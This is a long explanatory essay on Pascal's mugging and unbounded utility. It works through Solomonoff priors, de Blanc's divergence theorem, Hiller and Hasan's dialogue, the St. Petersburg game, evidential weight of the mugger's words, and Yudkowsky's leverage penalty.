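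A commenter on the forum post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* concludes that unbounded utility is acceptable as long as extremely good and bad events are unlikely enough. Pascal meets this condition if his credences fall as fast as k/N³. His expected return then stays finite even when he learns something new, because learning something he had given a probability of one in a thousand can increase it at most a thousandfold. But this does not explain why his credences should fall so fast, and one well-known way of setting priors makes them fall much more slowly.

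### Priors from program length

Solomonoff's priors, which Yudkowsky's AI approximates, depend on program length. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines them using a universal computer, which can run any program, with random bits on its input tape. The prior of a sequence is the probability that the computer's output begins with it. A program L bits long appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^-L, because each random bit has a 1/2 chance of matching the program's.

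*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) gives a closely related definition, which adds up a weight of 2^-L for every program that produces the sequence, where L is the program's length in bits. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. For example, if the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.

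These priors penalize long descriptions, but a large number can have a short description. Yudkowsky notes that writing out 3^^^3 in digits would take far more atoms than the known universe contains. Yet a short program could compute it by repeating a few simple steps, given enough time and memory.

Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to specify when he promises 3^^3 days, about 7.6 trillion, and each further arrow adds 10 bits. The story's prior is then about 10^-301, and the promise's expected value is practically zero. With one more arrow, the prior falls to about 10^-304, but the promise rises to 3^^^3 days, which is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes. A tower of only four threes has 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by 10^-304 removes about 304 of them.

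Yudkowsky concedes that magic powers from outside the Matrix are much more complicated than the phrase suggests, so their prior probability is far lower than one might think. But he argues that even if the probability had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has characters, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give more or less 3^^^^3.

Most large numbers have no such shortcut, so a program has to contain all their digits. This takes about log₂ N bits, which alone would make the prior proportional to 1/N. The program also has to mark where the number ends, which takes a few more bits and lowers the prior to roughly 1/(N × (log₂ N)²). This still falls more slowly than 1/N², so the expected values of all the promises add up to infinity even without up-arrows.

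The notes *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* apply similar reasoning to whole universes. They consider a program that contains everything a person has observed so far, so the universe it describes is certain to fit those observations. The program also contains a number m that determines how valuable the rest of the universe is. If the rest of the program takes C bits, the program's prior is about 2^-C/m. The notes leave out the extra bits needed to mark where m ends, but if the universe's value grows in proportion to m, the expected utility is infinite with or without them.

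### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved a more general result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). His agent gives the world a number representing an action and gets back a number representing the outcome. It has tried finitely many actions and is considering a new one, k. It gives some credence to every computable rule (one that a program could carry out) that fits the results so far.

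De Blanc requires the agent's credences to have a computable lower bound, meaning that a program can take any of these rules and calculate a positive number no greater than the agent's credence in it. The credences themselves need not be computable. Utility must be unbounded, and its size must never fall below some computable function that is itself unbounded. Any computable unbounded utility function meets this requirement.

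1. List all possible programs in a fixed order. Let B(n) be the largest number that any program up to the nth produces when given k, ignoring programs that never finish.
2. B cannot stay below any computable function F. If it did, one could write a program that finds its own place in the list, m, and outputs F(m). B(m) would then be at least F(m), which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
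3. Take the program that produced B(n) and turn it into a hypothesis about the world. This hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed, but predicts that action k will lead to an outcome with a utility of at least B(n), ignoring any minus sign.
4. Step 3 is a mechanical procedure and the credences have a computable lower bound. A program can therefore calculate a number q(n) such that the agent's credence in the new hypothesis is at least 1/q(n).
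5. By step 2, B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often. Each time, the hypothesis adds at least 1 to the agent's expected utility or subtracts at least 1 from it. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot settle on a finite total.

De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number of steps that a simple computer with n internal states can take before stopping. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) recounts Tibor Radó's 1962 proof that this function outgrows every function a computer can calculate. Up-arrow notation is computable, so the Busy Beaver function eventually overtakes it too. Making the prior fall faster with program length does not help if a program can still calculate the penalty.

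De Blanc concludes that the expected utilities for a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded. The theorem poses a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's AI than the original mugging does, because k can be any action the AI has not tried. Refusing to pay may therefore have no finite expected utility either, so the AI cannot conclude that paying is better. The mugger's argument fails, but the AI also cannot use expected utility to compare any other untried actions.

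### Which condition to give up

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and receives a new perception after each action. The theorem requires four conditions.

- The agent gives every computable environment a credence above zero.
- These credences have a computable lower bound above zero.
- The agent's utility depends only on its perceptions.
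- Utility is unbounded, and a program can confirm this from finite evidence. For any level of utility, there is some finite series of perceptions from which the program can tell that the total will exceed that level.

If utility has no upper limit in this sense, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, every expected utility is undefined. More evidence does not help, because de Blanc's proof uses environments that fit everything the agent has perceived. Conditionalizing on those perceptions never lowers the probability of these environments and may raise it.

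De Blanc suggests that perhaps an agent should not consider every computable environment, which would let it give some of them zero credence. But if it wrongly excluded one, no evidence could correct the mistake, just as no evidence could raise a zero credence in the mugger's story.

Another option is to give up the computable lower bound. Yudkowsky asks whether a hypothesis should lose probability for needing a lot of time or memory to compute, as well as for needing a long program. The Speed Prior works this way. According to *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), it considers both a program's length and the logarithm of its running time. A program L bits long that runs for T steps has a weight of about (2^-L)/T. The theorem no longer applies, because no program can calculate in advance how long every other program will run.

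If each happy day takes at least one step to compute, a program that produces N days must run for at least N steps. Its weight is then at most 2^-L/N, so it adds at most 2^-L to the expected return. These contributions add up to at most 1 across all programs, so the expected return is finite, even if the weights have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Yudkowsky calls this a hack that solves the problem, but doubts that it is true. A rough simulation of one mind would take far less computation than real quantum physics, and lights on a backdrop would take less memory than galaxies. An agent with such a prior might have to believe that the galaxies it sees are only lights on a backdrop.

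De Blanc thinks the most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares this to caring about one's perceptions of family and friends rather than the people themselves. The assumption fits Bostrom's mugging fairly well, since Pascal would experience the happy days, but not Yudkowsky's, where the victims are outside the Matrix and the person deciding may never perceive them. Without the assumption, the 2009 theorem does not apply, but expected utilities may still diverge, and de Blanc thinks it may be possible to extend his argument.

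An agent could also have an unbounded utility function that no program can calculate. De Blanc's example values a series of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. He says expected utility is then finite, which is correct for his paper's example prior, where the ith program on a list gets a weight proportional to 2^-i. Solomonoff's weights fall much more slowly along such a list, so expected utility can still diverge. Either way, hardly anyone values their experiences only for their complexity.

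Finally, utility could be bounded, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest approach. Wyeth and Hutter's more recent *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also ends up with bounded utility for AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's priors with expected utility. The paper lets AIXI pursue a wide range of goals but requires its utility function to be continuous, so two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. When only finitely many things can happen at each step, a continuous utility function has to be bounded.

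Wyeth and Hutter require continuity because without it there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at time t earns a reward of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This utility function never exceeds 1, so bounded utility does not guarantee that a best policy exists.

### The mugger brings his friends

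Hiller and Hasan dramatize the problem of adding up promises. Their Pascal has refused to quote odds before he hears an offer, so the mugger asks for a formula that gives a probability for each number of days he might promise. Pascal puts his chance of getting even one day of bliss at about one in a billion, and proposes this formula for x days:

p(x) = 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

The probability falls almost in proportion to 1/x for large promises, and no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. But Pascal does not know which promise the mugger will make. When pressed, he guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2^x. His expected return is then the sum, over every whole number n from 1 upward, of

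n / (2^n × 10^6 × (n + 1,000))

Hiller and Hasan give the total as about 1 × 10^-9 days, but it is about 1.994 × 10^-9. The sum of n/2^n is 2, and the other factor in each term that contributes much to the total is close to 10^-9. The corrected total is less than two ten-thousandths of a second of bliss, so Pascal should still keep his wallet.

The mugger complains that Pascal's guess is pessimistic, since he intends to promise a lot of days. A more generous guess would not help him, because every promise is worth less than a millionth of a day, so their average must be too, whatever probabilities Pascal gives them.

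The mugger therefore brings in his Boss, who has much greater powers. If he was going to promise x days, she says, another 2^x people like him are silently promising the same number. He argues that each of them is at least as likely to deliver as he is. Pascal's expected return becomes the sum of

(2^n × n) / (2^n × 10^6 × (n + 1,000))

The two factors of 2^n cancel, leaving terms that rise toward one millionth. The total passes one day after about a million terms and keeps growing without limit. Pascal objects that the story about the helpers is crazy and gives it one chance in 1,000 quadrillion. That credence divides every term by 10^18, so the total takes about 10^24 terms to reach one day, but it still grows without limit.

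The Boss succeeds partly because she chooses the number of helpers after Pascal has given his probabilities. If she had claimed 1.9^x helpers instead of 2^x, they would have been worth less than half a millionth of a day in total.

She also divides one enormous promise into many smaller ones. Suppose the mugger was going to promise 20 days. About a million helpers then promise 20 days each, for a total of 21 million days. Pascal's formula gives each helper about one chance in a billion of delivering, so their promises are worth about 0.02 days in total. If one person had promised all 21 million days, the same formula would make that promise worth just under a millionth of a day. Dividing the promise gets around a formula that was supposed to make Pascal more doubtful of larger rewards.

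Pascal responds by changing the formula. In the presence of 2^x helpers, he now gives a promise of x days a probability of

p(x) = 1 / (10^6 × (2^x + 1,000))

He includes the helpers and divides by 10 quadrillion because their story is so implausible. Hiller and Hasan give the result as about 1 × 10^-25 days, but with the helpers included it is about 5.3 × 10^-24 days. The correction does not change his decision.

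The mugger admits that the mathematics works, but asks what reason Pascal has for the new formula apart from wanting to keep his wallet. Pascal cannot think of one, and he sums up his position as a choice between four unsatisfactory responses.

- He can give a probability with a lower limit above zero. The mugger will then promise enough to outweigh it.
- He can let the probability fall at the same rate as the reward grows. The helpers then make his expected return infinite.
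- He can let the probability fall exponentially faster, and change the formula whenever the mugger comes up with something new. This is ad hoc.
- He can refuse to give any formula. He then has no principled reason to refuse here and not elsewhere, and may wonder whether he can give probabilities for anything.

Pascal could stop changing his formula if it covered the total number of days he might receive, however many people had promised them. If his credence in receiving exactly N days fell as fast as 1/N³, his expected return would stay finite with any number of helpers. He would still need a reason to choose that formula, and Solomonoff's priors do not provide one. They assign far more credence to 3^^^3 days than the formula does, because the number has such a short description.

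### The St. Petersburg game

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal recognizes the trick from a game in St. Petersburg, where he paid a million rubles to play and won four. Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the problem in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2^n dollars if this takes n flips. She has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each possibility adds a dollar to the expected value, so the total is infinite.

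In the St. Petersburg game, the chance of winning at least N dollars is 2/N whenever N is one of the prizes. Suppose Pascal has a probability of k/N² of receiving exactly N happy days from a single benefactor. His chance of receiving at least N days is then about k/N, which falls at the same rate as the chance in the game, though it starts much lower.

The mugger argues that his offer is harder to refuse than the St. Petersburg game. A gambler in that game has to worry about both an unlucky run of the coin and whether the house can pay. Hiller and Hasan quote the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who replied that anyone offering the game is a liar, because he is pretending to have "an indefinitely large bank." If the house has 2^40 dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, and pays out everything it has after a longer run, the game is worth only $41. Pascal has to consider only the chance that the mugger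 will deliver, and the probability he gives already reflects his doubts. Each extra dollar is also worth less to a person as they get richer, whereas Pascal values every happy day equally.

The contrast is weaker than the mugger suggests. If a gambler who values every dollar equally gives one chance in a billion to the house having unlimited funds, her expected winnings are still infinite. Jeffrey's reply works only if she is certain that the bank's funds are limited. A more important difference is that the coin fixes the odds in St. Petersburg, whereas Pascal can reconsider the probabilities he gave the mugger. This lets him escape, but he can then be accused of choosing whatever probabilities let him keep his wallet.

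Some theorists accept infinite expectations and try to compare them. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes many infinite values. He assigns one of these, ω, to the endless sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …. He values the St. Petersburg game at log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but much smaller than ω. A 50% chance of playing is worth half as much, whereas under the standard theory both are simply infinite.

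This would not help Pascal keep his wallet, because a tiny k multiplied by an infinite value such as log ω is still infinite, which is more than the one day his wallet is worth. But any ordinary chance of an eternity in heaven, valued at ω, would outweigh the chance of a finite reward from the mugger, even if the mugger's reward had infinite expected value. Pascal's original wager would therefore take priority over the mugging. The values also depend on the order of addition. Ord sums the St. Petersburg game over every possible amount of money in turn, and notes that summing it flip by flip gives ω instead.

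### An offer nobody has made

The St. Petersburg game needs a coin and someone to run it, but the mugger points out that his offer is always available. He could at any time tell Pascal to wire him 1,000 livres in exchange for some fantastic number of days of life. He adds that he need not even make the offer, since anyone can imagine it.

This works because expected utility depends on every hypothesis a person gives some credence, whether or not anyone has asserted it. If she thinks there is one chance in 10^30 that the next passer-by is a secret benefactor with unlimited power, she can imagine a reward of 10^31 happy days and calculate that handing over a wallet worth one happy day has an expected return of ten. De Blanc's theorem involves no mugger either, because the hypotheses that make the expected utility sum diverge are among the agent's possibilities from the beginning.

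In the standard theory, if Pascal's expected return is already infinite, a stranger's words cannot make it larger. They also cannot make it finite by making the stranger's story less credible, because an infinite sum divided by 10^18, or by any other finite number, is still infinite. If Pascal's credences fall fast enough as the payoffs grow for his expected return to be finite, the stranger's words can change his decision, but only to the extent that they are evidence.

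## What the mugger's words are worth as evidence

A novelist invents a character called an Operator of the Seventh Dimension. A stranger in an alley tells Pascal that he is such an Operator and asks for his wallet. The novelist and Pascal now have the same hypothesis in mind. Suppose each starts with a prior of 10^-20. Only Pascal has new evidence, and its likelihood ratio determines how far and in which direction his credence should move.

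Readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post argued about this difference. One pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all he knew, cause endless suffering outside the simulation, but he saw no reason to avoid typing it. Another agreed that he could ignore that possibility, because nothing favors it over the possibility that typing the letters saves lives, but thought the mugger's threat was at least a shred of evidence. A reader also suggested that whoever runs the simulation might have put the thought of QWERTYUIOP into the typist's mind. In that case the novelist's idea would be evidence too, though very weak, since novelists have such ideas without any help.

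### How often liars tell this story

Bostrom's mugger thinks his word must count slightly in his favor, while Hiller and Hasan think it counts against him. In a footnote, they apply Bayes' theorem to everything Pascal observes, which is that a man claiming vast powers is standing in an alley trying to get a wallet. If a man with such powers is much less likely to do this than a man without them, the likelihood ratio is below 1, and the mugger's speech should make Pascal more doubtful.

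Suppose one in 1,000 powerless strangers in alleys would tell this story, but only one in 10,000 beings with real powers would. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, so hearing the story lowers Pascal's credence that the mugger has real powers from 10^-20 to 10^-21.

Neither figure is easy to estimate, and the answer could come out the other way. In *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*, a blogger writes that even the bare claim has a very high likelihood ratio in favor of the story. Ordinary strangers hardly ever say such things. If only one in 10 million of them did, and Operators still did so one time in 10,000, the ratio would be 1,000. A commenter on the same post thinks the pitch is less surprising than that, since a poorly dressed person who approaches someone on the street is quite likely to make an outlandish claim and ask for money.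 People who know the thought experiment might also make the pitch for fun, and the blogger puts the chance that someone will do this to him within the year at one in ten or more.

The mugger's motives are just as hard to infer. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that a being with real powers would do better to exaggerate them and ask for six or ten dollars. Another replied that someone who really could kill 3^^^3 people would have no reason to exaggerate. A third imagined a mugger who had made smaller threats before and always kept his word, which should count as some evidence. Someone replied that if an old friend with a perfect record made this claim, a brain disease that causes compulsive lying would be a far better explanation than reality-breaking powers. A record of honesty makes a deliberate lie less likely but does little to rule out delusion.

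This dispute matters less for Pascal's decision than it seems to. The table shows what a promise of 10^30 happy days is worth to him at different likelihood ratios, if his prior is 10^-20.

| Likelihood ratio of the mugger's story | Pascal's credence afterwards | Expected return, in happy days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-17 | 10 trillion |
| 1 | 10^-20 | 10 billion |
| 0.1 | 10^-21 | 1 billion |
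| 10^-12 | 10^-32 | 0.01 |

With Hiller and Hasan's kind of ratio, Pascal believes the mugger even less than before, but his expected return is still a billion days for a wallet worth one day. He should refuse only in the last row, and even there the mugger can raise the expected return to ten days by promising 10^33 days instead. So discrediting the speaker does not by itself block the argument. Hiller and Hasan do not claim that it does, and rest their main case on what Pascal might gain by refusing.

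The ratio could protect Pascal if it fell as the promise grew. A liar can name a large number as easily as a small one, so a larger number might look more like a lie. But this would cancel a promise of 3^^^3 days only if Operators who could keep that promise were about 3^^^3 times less likely than liars to make it. Nobody knows enough about how such beings behave to say that they are. When Yudkowsky's readers suggested that a threat might be extremely weak evidence, one reply was that nothing could be that weak.

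### Picking one story out of millions

There is a good reason to give a detailed story a very low prior, though the figure of 10^-20 may look arbitrary. Yudkowsky explains why in *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), using the example of a murder in Largeville, a town of a million people. The police have no witnesses or fingerprints. A detective proposes that they consider whether Mortimer Q. Snodgrass of 128 Ordinary Lane did it, since he could have. The detective has not accused Mortimer, but if he has no reason to name Mortimer rather than any of the other 999,999 residents, he has skipped most of the work of an investigation.

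Yudkowsky measures that work in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds. If one box in a billion contains a diamond, it takes about 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes, and only four more to make one of those ten more likely than not to hold it. By the same measure, it takes about 20 bits to single out one resident of Largeville. Nearly all the evidence for a true belief is used to narrow the possibilities to a few, before anyone starts to compare those few.

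Someone who singles out a hypothesis without evidence will misread later evidence. Yudkowsky writes that "attention without evidence is more than halfway to belief without evidence." In his example, three detectives in Largeville, a city of a million people, each name a personal enemy as a murder suspect, and only Mortimer has brown hair. A witness then reports that the killer had brown hair, and the police conclude that it was Mortimer. If 400,000 people in Largeville have brown hair, the report should have raised his probability only from one in a million to one in 400,000. The police made this mistake because they treated the three named people as the only suspects.

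Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that people are often right to favor a hypothesis because somebody has named it. Someone told that a red-hot stove will burn her hand should take this more seriously than the idea that touching it will win her the lottery, because she can assume the warning comes from experience. This is correct, and Yudkowsky allows for it by letting his detective act on hearsay from an informant. Naming a hypothesis is evidence for it when the person who names it would probably have named something else if it were false.

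Testimony can be very strong evidence. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with 10 million tickets. It gets the number wrong one time in 100, and all wrong numbers are equally likely. If the printed number won, the chance that the paper would print it is 0.99. If another number won, the chance is 0.01 divided among nearly 10 million wrong numbers, or about one in a billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost a billion, and a reader should be 99 percent sure of a result that had a prior probability of one in 10 million.

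The mugger's story has a tiny prior too, but lies are not random in the way misprints are. A liar who wants a wallet picks a story that he hopes will get him one, and a story about unlimited rewards is an obvious choice. Only the incidental details work like the lottery number. If an Operator might come from any of 1,000 dimensions, Pascal would have to divide his credence of 10^-20 that the man is an Operator among them, leaving 10^-23 for the Seventh. An honest Operator would name his own dimension, while a liar might pick any of the 1,000. Hearing "Seventh" therefore raises Pascal's credence in that version to 10^-20, at the expense of the other 999, but his credence that the man is an Operator of any kind stays the same.

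### Credences that fall as the promise grows

If the mugger's manner and motives cannot offset an unlimited promise, Pascal might look for a reason to believe larger promises less. In *Counting on numbers*, a reply to Bostrom, Baumann (2009) finds one in the original dialogue, where the mugger does not object when Pascal trusts him less to deliver the larger sum of livres. Like Hiller and Hasan after him, Baumann compares quoting odds in advance to going first in a contest to name the higher number. He adds a version in which the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. Few people would agree to go first in this version, which is the same game.

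This shows why the order of the questions is unfair, but not how fast Pascal's credence should fall. One of Yudkowsky's readers tried to work that out from his own reactions. He would be worried if someone threatened to kill one person unless he paid $5,000, very slightly less worried if the threat were to kill ten people, and about ten times less worried if it were to kill 1,000. He would ignore a threat to kill a million. He concluded that credence in a threat falls faster than the threat grows.

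His reactions make sense for human criminals, few of whom could kill 1,000 people and almost none a million. But this reason no longer applies once the claim exceeds what any human could do. A man who can create a trillion people by magic may not need much more magic to create 3^^^3. Yudkowsky also objected to the general rule. The laws of physics don't depend on how bad an outcome would be. Before the first atomic bomb, physicists had to calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and he asks whether they should have skipped the calculation on the grounds that so many deaths must be improbable.

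In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the writer Gwern looks for the rate at which credence should fall as a promise grows by asking how a mugger could exploit the wrong rate. If credence falls too slowly, the mugger can promise more, and if it falls faster than the promise grows, he can divide a large promise into small ones. Suppose a person gives a 2 percent chance to a promise of a dollar in return for a penny. The promise is worth two cents to her, so she pays. If her credence falls with the square of the promise, she gives a chance of five in a billion to a promise of $2,000 in return for $20, and refuses. So the mugger asks for a penny and says that he will ask 1,999 more times. She agrees each time, and ends up making the trade she had refused.

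Lowering credence in exact proportion to the promise would not make a person treat one large offer and many small ones alike, which is Gwern's reason for recommending it. If her credence is 2 percent divided by the number of dollars promised, every promise is worth two cents to her, so she would still pay a penny 2,000 times but refuse to pay $20 once. The mugger's Boss in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue exploits the same weakness.

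Gwern's conclusion holds only if the credence also rises in proportion to the price. If each dollar she hands over then had an expected return of 90 cents, she would refuse every offer, however the mugger divided them. If the expected return began at $1.10, she would pay at first, but each broken promise would lower it until she stopped, which would limit her losses. But this rule requires her to think that a man who asks for $20 is two thousand times as likely to deliver a given sum as a man who asks for a penny, and it is hard to think of a reason for that.

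A different approach is to treat the promise as a measurement that may be badly wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a blog post of August 2011 as a way of assessing claims about how much good a donation would do. A person starts with a prior about how much good actions of that kind usually do, and combines it with the estimate in front of her. If both the prior and the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve, and the prior is centered on zero, then

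adjusted estimate = X × s² / (s² + e²)

Here X is the original estimate, s is the spread of the prior and e is the typical size of the error. If s is 1, an estimate of 10 from a careful study with a typical error of 1 becomes 5. An estimate of 10 that is little more than a guess, with a typical error of 10, becomes about 0.1. When someone makes a claim without evidence, the true value could easily be zero, so the error is about as large as the claim. A guess of 1,000 then becomes about 0.001, which means the mugger's offer is worth less the more he promises.

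Unlike a fixed penalty on large effects, this adjustment shrinks when the evidence is good. An estimate of 1,000 with a typical error of 0.1 falls only to about 990. Karnofsky objects to a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and gives no strong argument that it can achieve anything. He does not think that the possibility of a vast benefit counts against a cause.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A bell curve gives almost no credence to values far from its center, so it nearly rules out enormous effects. If the prior falls slowly enough, the adjusted value of an unsupported claim grows with the size of the claim, and the mugger's argument succeeds again. Pascal can use Karnofsky's method to combine a prior with a doubtful claim, but he still needs a reason for choosing a prior that falls fast enough.

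*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story and applies a related idea to Pascal's own calculation of what the offer is worth, treating it as a doubtful measurement. A friend named Arnauld advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him plan for future muggings.

### Hanson's proposal and the leverage penalty

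In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for doubting large claims. Other readers had proposed giving a low prior to situations in which many people suffer. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such situations correlate little with what any random person claims they can bring about.

Yudkowsky missed the point until another commenter, Michael Vassar, restated it. If 3^^^^3 people exist, only a few of them can have sole control over whether the others live, so anyone who seems to have such control should ask how likely she is to be one of the few. *Pascal's Muggle* calls the resulting reduction in the prior a leverage penalty.

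The size of the penalty comes from counting. Suppose a world has X people, and one person's fate depends on at most 10 decisions, each involving at most 10 people. A person picked at random then has at most a 100/X chance of being one of those responsible for the fate of all X. When the mugger raises the number of victims, he also lowers the chance that Pascal is the person who can save them. The two changes cancel, so the expected number of lives saved no longer depends on how many victims he names.

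In Bostrom's version, the mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself, so counting people does not help. But Yudkowsky notes that the argument also works for causal nodes (points in a network of causes and effects), so Pascal could count days instead. If the promise is true, his life will contain more than 10^18 days, and he will spend only one of them deciding what to do in the alley. If he reasons as though he could have found himself on any of those days, the chance that today is the day in the alley is about 10^-18. This offsets the promise, though someone who doesn't think it makes sense to treat today as a random sample from his own life will reject the step.

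Yudkowsky's readers looked for stories that the penalty would miss. One proposed that the mugger threaten to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. Pascal may care about the pigs' suffering but be sure that he is not a pig, so their number does not make his own position surprising. The penalty works only if he might have been any of the beings he cares about. Counting causal nodes avoids this problem because pigs are part of the causal network too.

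Another reader suggested that the mugger could make sure all his victims knew they were victims. Pascal, who hasn't been told he is a victim, could then rule out being one. *Pascal's Muggle* provides the basis for a reply. Among 3^^^3 victims, an enormous number would hallucinate by chance that they were standing in an alley with the power to save everyone else. No experience a human could have would be rare enough to distinguish Pascal from them.

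The leverage penalty alone is not enough to justify refusing the mugger. Yudkowsky imagines a man who gives a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 to the claim that five dollars will save 3^^^3 people. The mugger points out that five dollars would then save one life on average, which is a bargain. The man asks whether a penny would save a five-hundredth as many people, and the mugger agrees. This smaller claim is 500 times more probable under the penalty, so the penny also saves one life on average, and the man pays it. Yudkowsky therefore wants to combine the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses. If the story of magic powers takes 1,000 bits to describe, the five dollars will save only about 10^-301 lives on average.

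Gwern's objection uses a more ordinary case, global warming. A fix would affect everyone who lives over the coming centuries or millennia, perhaps trillions of people. With a penalty of 1/X for affecting X people, people today should start by putting their chance of making a difference at one in hundreds of billions or less, which seems far too pessimistic.

Yudkowsky answers that ordinary evidence can overcome a prior this small. He gives a larger example, in which the future of the reachable galaxies could contain 10^80 centuries of life and depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10^-68, which takes around 226 bits of evidence to overcome. A person's eyes send her brain about a megabit a second, so if only people on Earth have experiences like hers, looking around the room gives her enough evidence. For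 the trillions of people affected by global warming, about 40 bits would be enough.

Gwern also points out that the universe may contain infinitely many people, in which case each of them could affect X others. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the counting argument works only if the total is finite. He suspects that if problems arise only when infinity is involved, infinity itself may be the cause.

### A rift in the sky

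Yudkowsky's own main objection concerns numbers so large that no evidence could match them. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10^100. The other man says that he could hardly be in a position to do so much good, puts the probability at one in a googolplex and refuses. He still refuses after the mugger's clothes turn into robes full of tiny galaxies, the sky tears open, people in the next street scream, and a giant image of the mugger appears, seated at a keyboard.

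By his own rule, the mugger's target is right to keep doubting that five dollars will save a googolplex of people. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about a googol bits of evidence, but a century of eyesight at a megabit a second supplies only about 3 × 10^15. The chance that his neurons rearranged themselves at random and made him hallucinate the whole scene is also higher than one in a googolplex. A prior that small is almost as hard to change as a credence of zero, so he can come to believe that the mugger has extraordinary powers, but never the claim about the five dollars.

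The second half of the story involves no magic. A few days later, a colleague at the physics institute where the man works shows him some simple equations that account exactly for all the data on dark energy. He works out that if they are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run computations that support a googolplex of people. That would give everyone now on Earth enormous influence over the future, so he tells his colleague that the equations must be false. This case is more damaging because he rejects a theory because of what people might someday do with it, however well it fits the observations.

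One reply is that a person can react sensibly to the rift without believing the mugger. Suppose Pascal's prior is 1/3^^^3, and the rift is a billion times as probable if the mugger is telling the truth as if he is not. Pascal's credence rises to a billion divided by 3^^^3, still practically nothing. But with 3^^^3 lives at stake, he can expect to save a billion lives for five dollars, so he should pay. His decision now depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger chose.

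Yudkowsky finds this less foolish than ignoring the rift, but he is uneasy about a man who pays while remaining certain that he is doing no good. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the complexity penalty. If the offer was initially worth 10^-301 lives, evidence of a billion to one raises that only to 10^-292, and Pascal should keep his five dollars even after seeing the rift. For him to pay, the rift would have to provide about 1,000 bits of evidence instead of 30.

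The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends priors that penalize very large payoffs, but concedes that later evidence may bring the problem back. If evidence can override any such penalty, a person may one day have to stake everything on a long shot. If it can't, she is like the man who rejects his colleague's equations.

The blogger in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky)* refuses to pay until the mugger tears a rift in the sky, and thinks nearly everyone would do the same. Before the rift, the mugger has only a story that anyone can tell, and people who reward it will hear it more often. But tearing open the sky costs more than five dollars, so a mugger who can do it has nothing to gain by lying for the money. A commenter adds that the rift is also stronger evidence than the speech. Ordinary strangers do make outlandish claims, so after the speech it is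 still fairly likely that the mugger is one of them, but ordinary strangers cannot produce rifts. Another commenter objects that without a leverage penalty these considerations make no difference, since even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex of lives outweighs any number of swindles. The blogger replies that he allows himself to be inconsistent. He settled on his way of deciding before he heard the claim, and he does not abandon it merely because the claim has raised the probability.

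Yudkowsky accepts a similar inconsistency. If the sky split open, he would pay the five dollars, admit that his prior must have been wrong and listen carefully to whatever the mugger said about it. If a prior of 10^-100 is well judged, evidence favoring the hypothesis by 10 billion to one should almost never turn up. When it does, the most likely explanation is a mistake in setting the prior or judging the evidence. He compares this to mathematics, where a person might give a theorem a 50 percent chance of being true, then raise it to 91 percent after seeing a lemma that makes the proof obvious, even though the theorem had followed from her axioms all along.

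His mugger sees an opening. He asks Yudkowsky to imagine the rift, gets him to admit that it would change his mind, and argues that his credence must therefore be substantial already. The laws of probability support the mugger here, since

Cr(story) ≥ Cr(story | rift) × Cr(rift)

If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a billion that he will see a rift, and would give the mugger's story a credence of 1 percent if he did, his credence today must be at least one in 100 billion. With 3^^^3 lives at stake, that is more than enough to make paying the mugger worthwhile in expectation. Anyone who always conditionalizes must accept this. Yudkowsky replies that raising one's credence after seeing a rift would be correcting an error in one's prior, not conditionalizing, and that only a real rift could reveal the error. This is a reasonable reply for a human, because people do discover that they have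 misjudged what their own assumptions imply. It is much harder to turn into a rule that an AI could follow, and Yudkowsky describes this part of his proposal as underspecified.

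## The scenarios nobody mentioned

Whether Pascal should pay depends on how much more likely the happy days are if he pays than if he refuses. Let p be his credence that he will receive N happy days if he hands over his wallet, and q his credence that he will receive them if he keeps it. If the wallet is worth c, he should pay when

(p − q) × N > c

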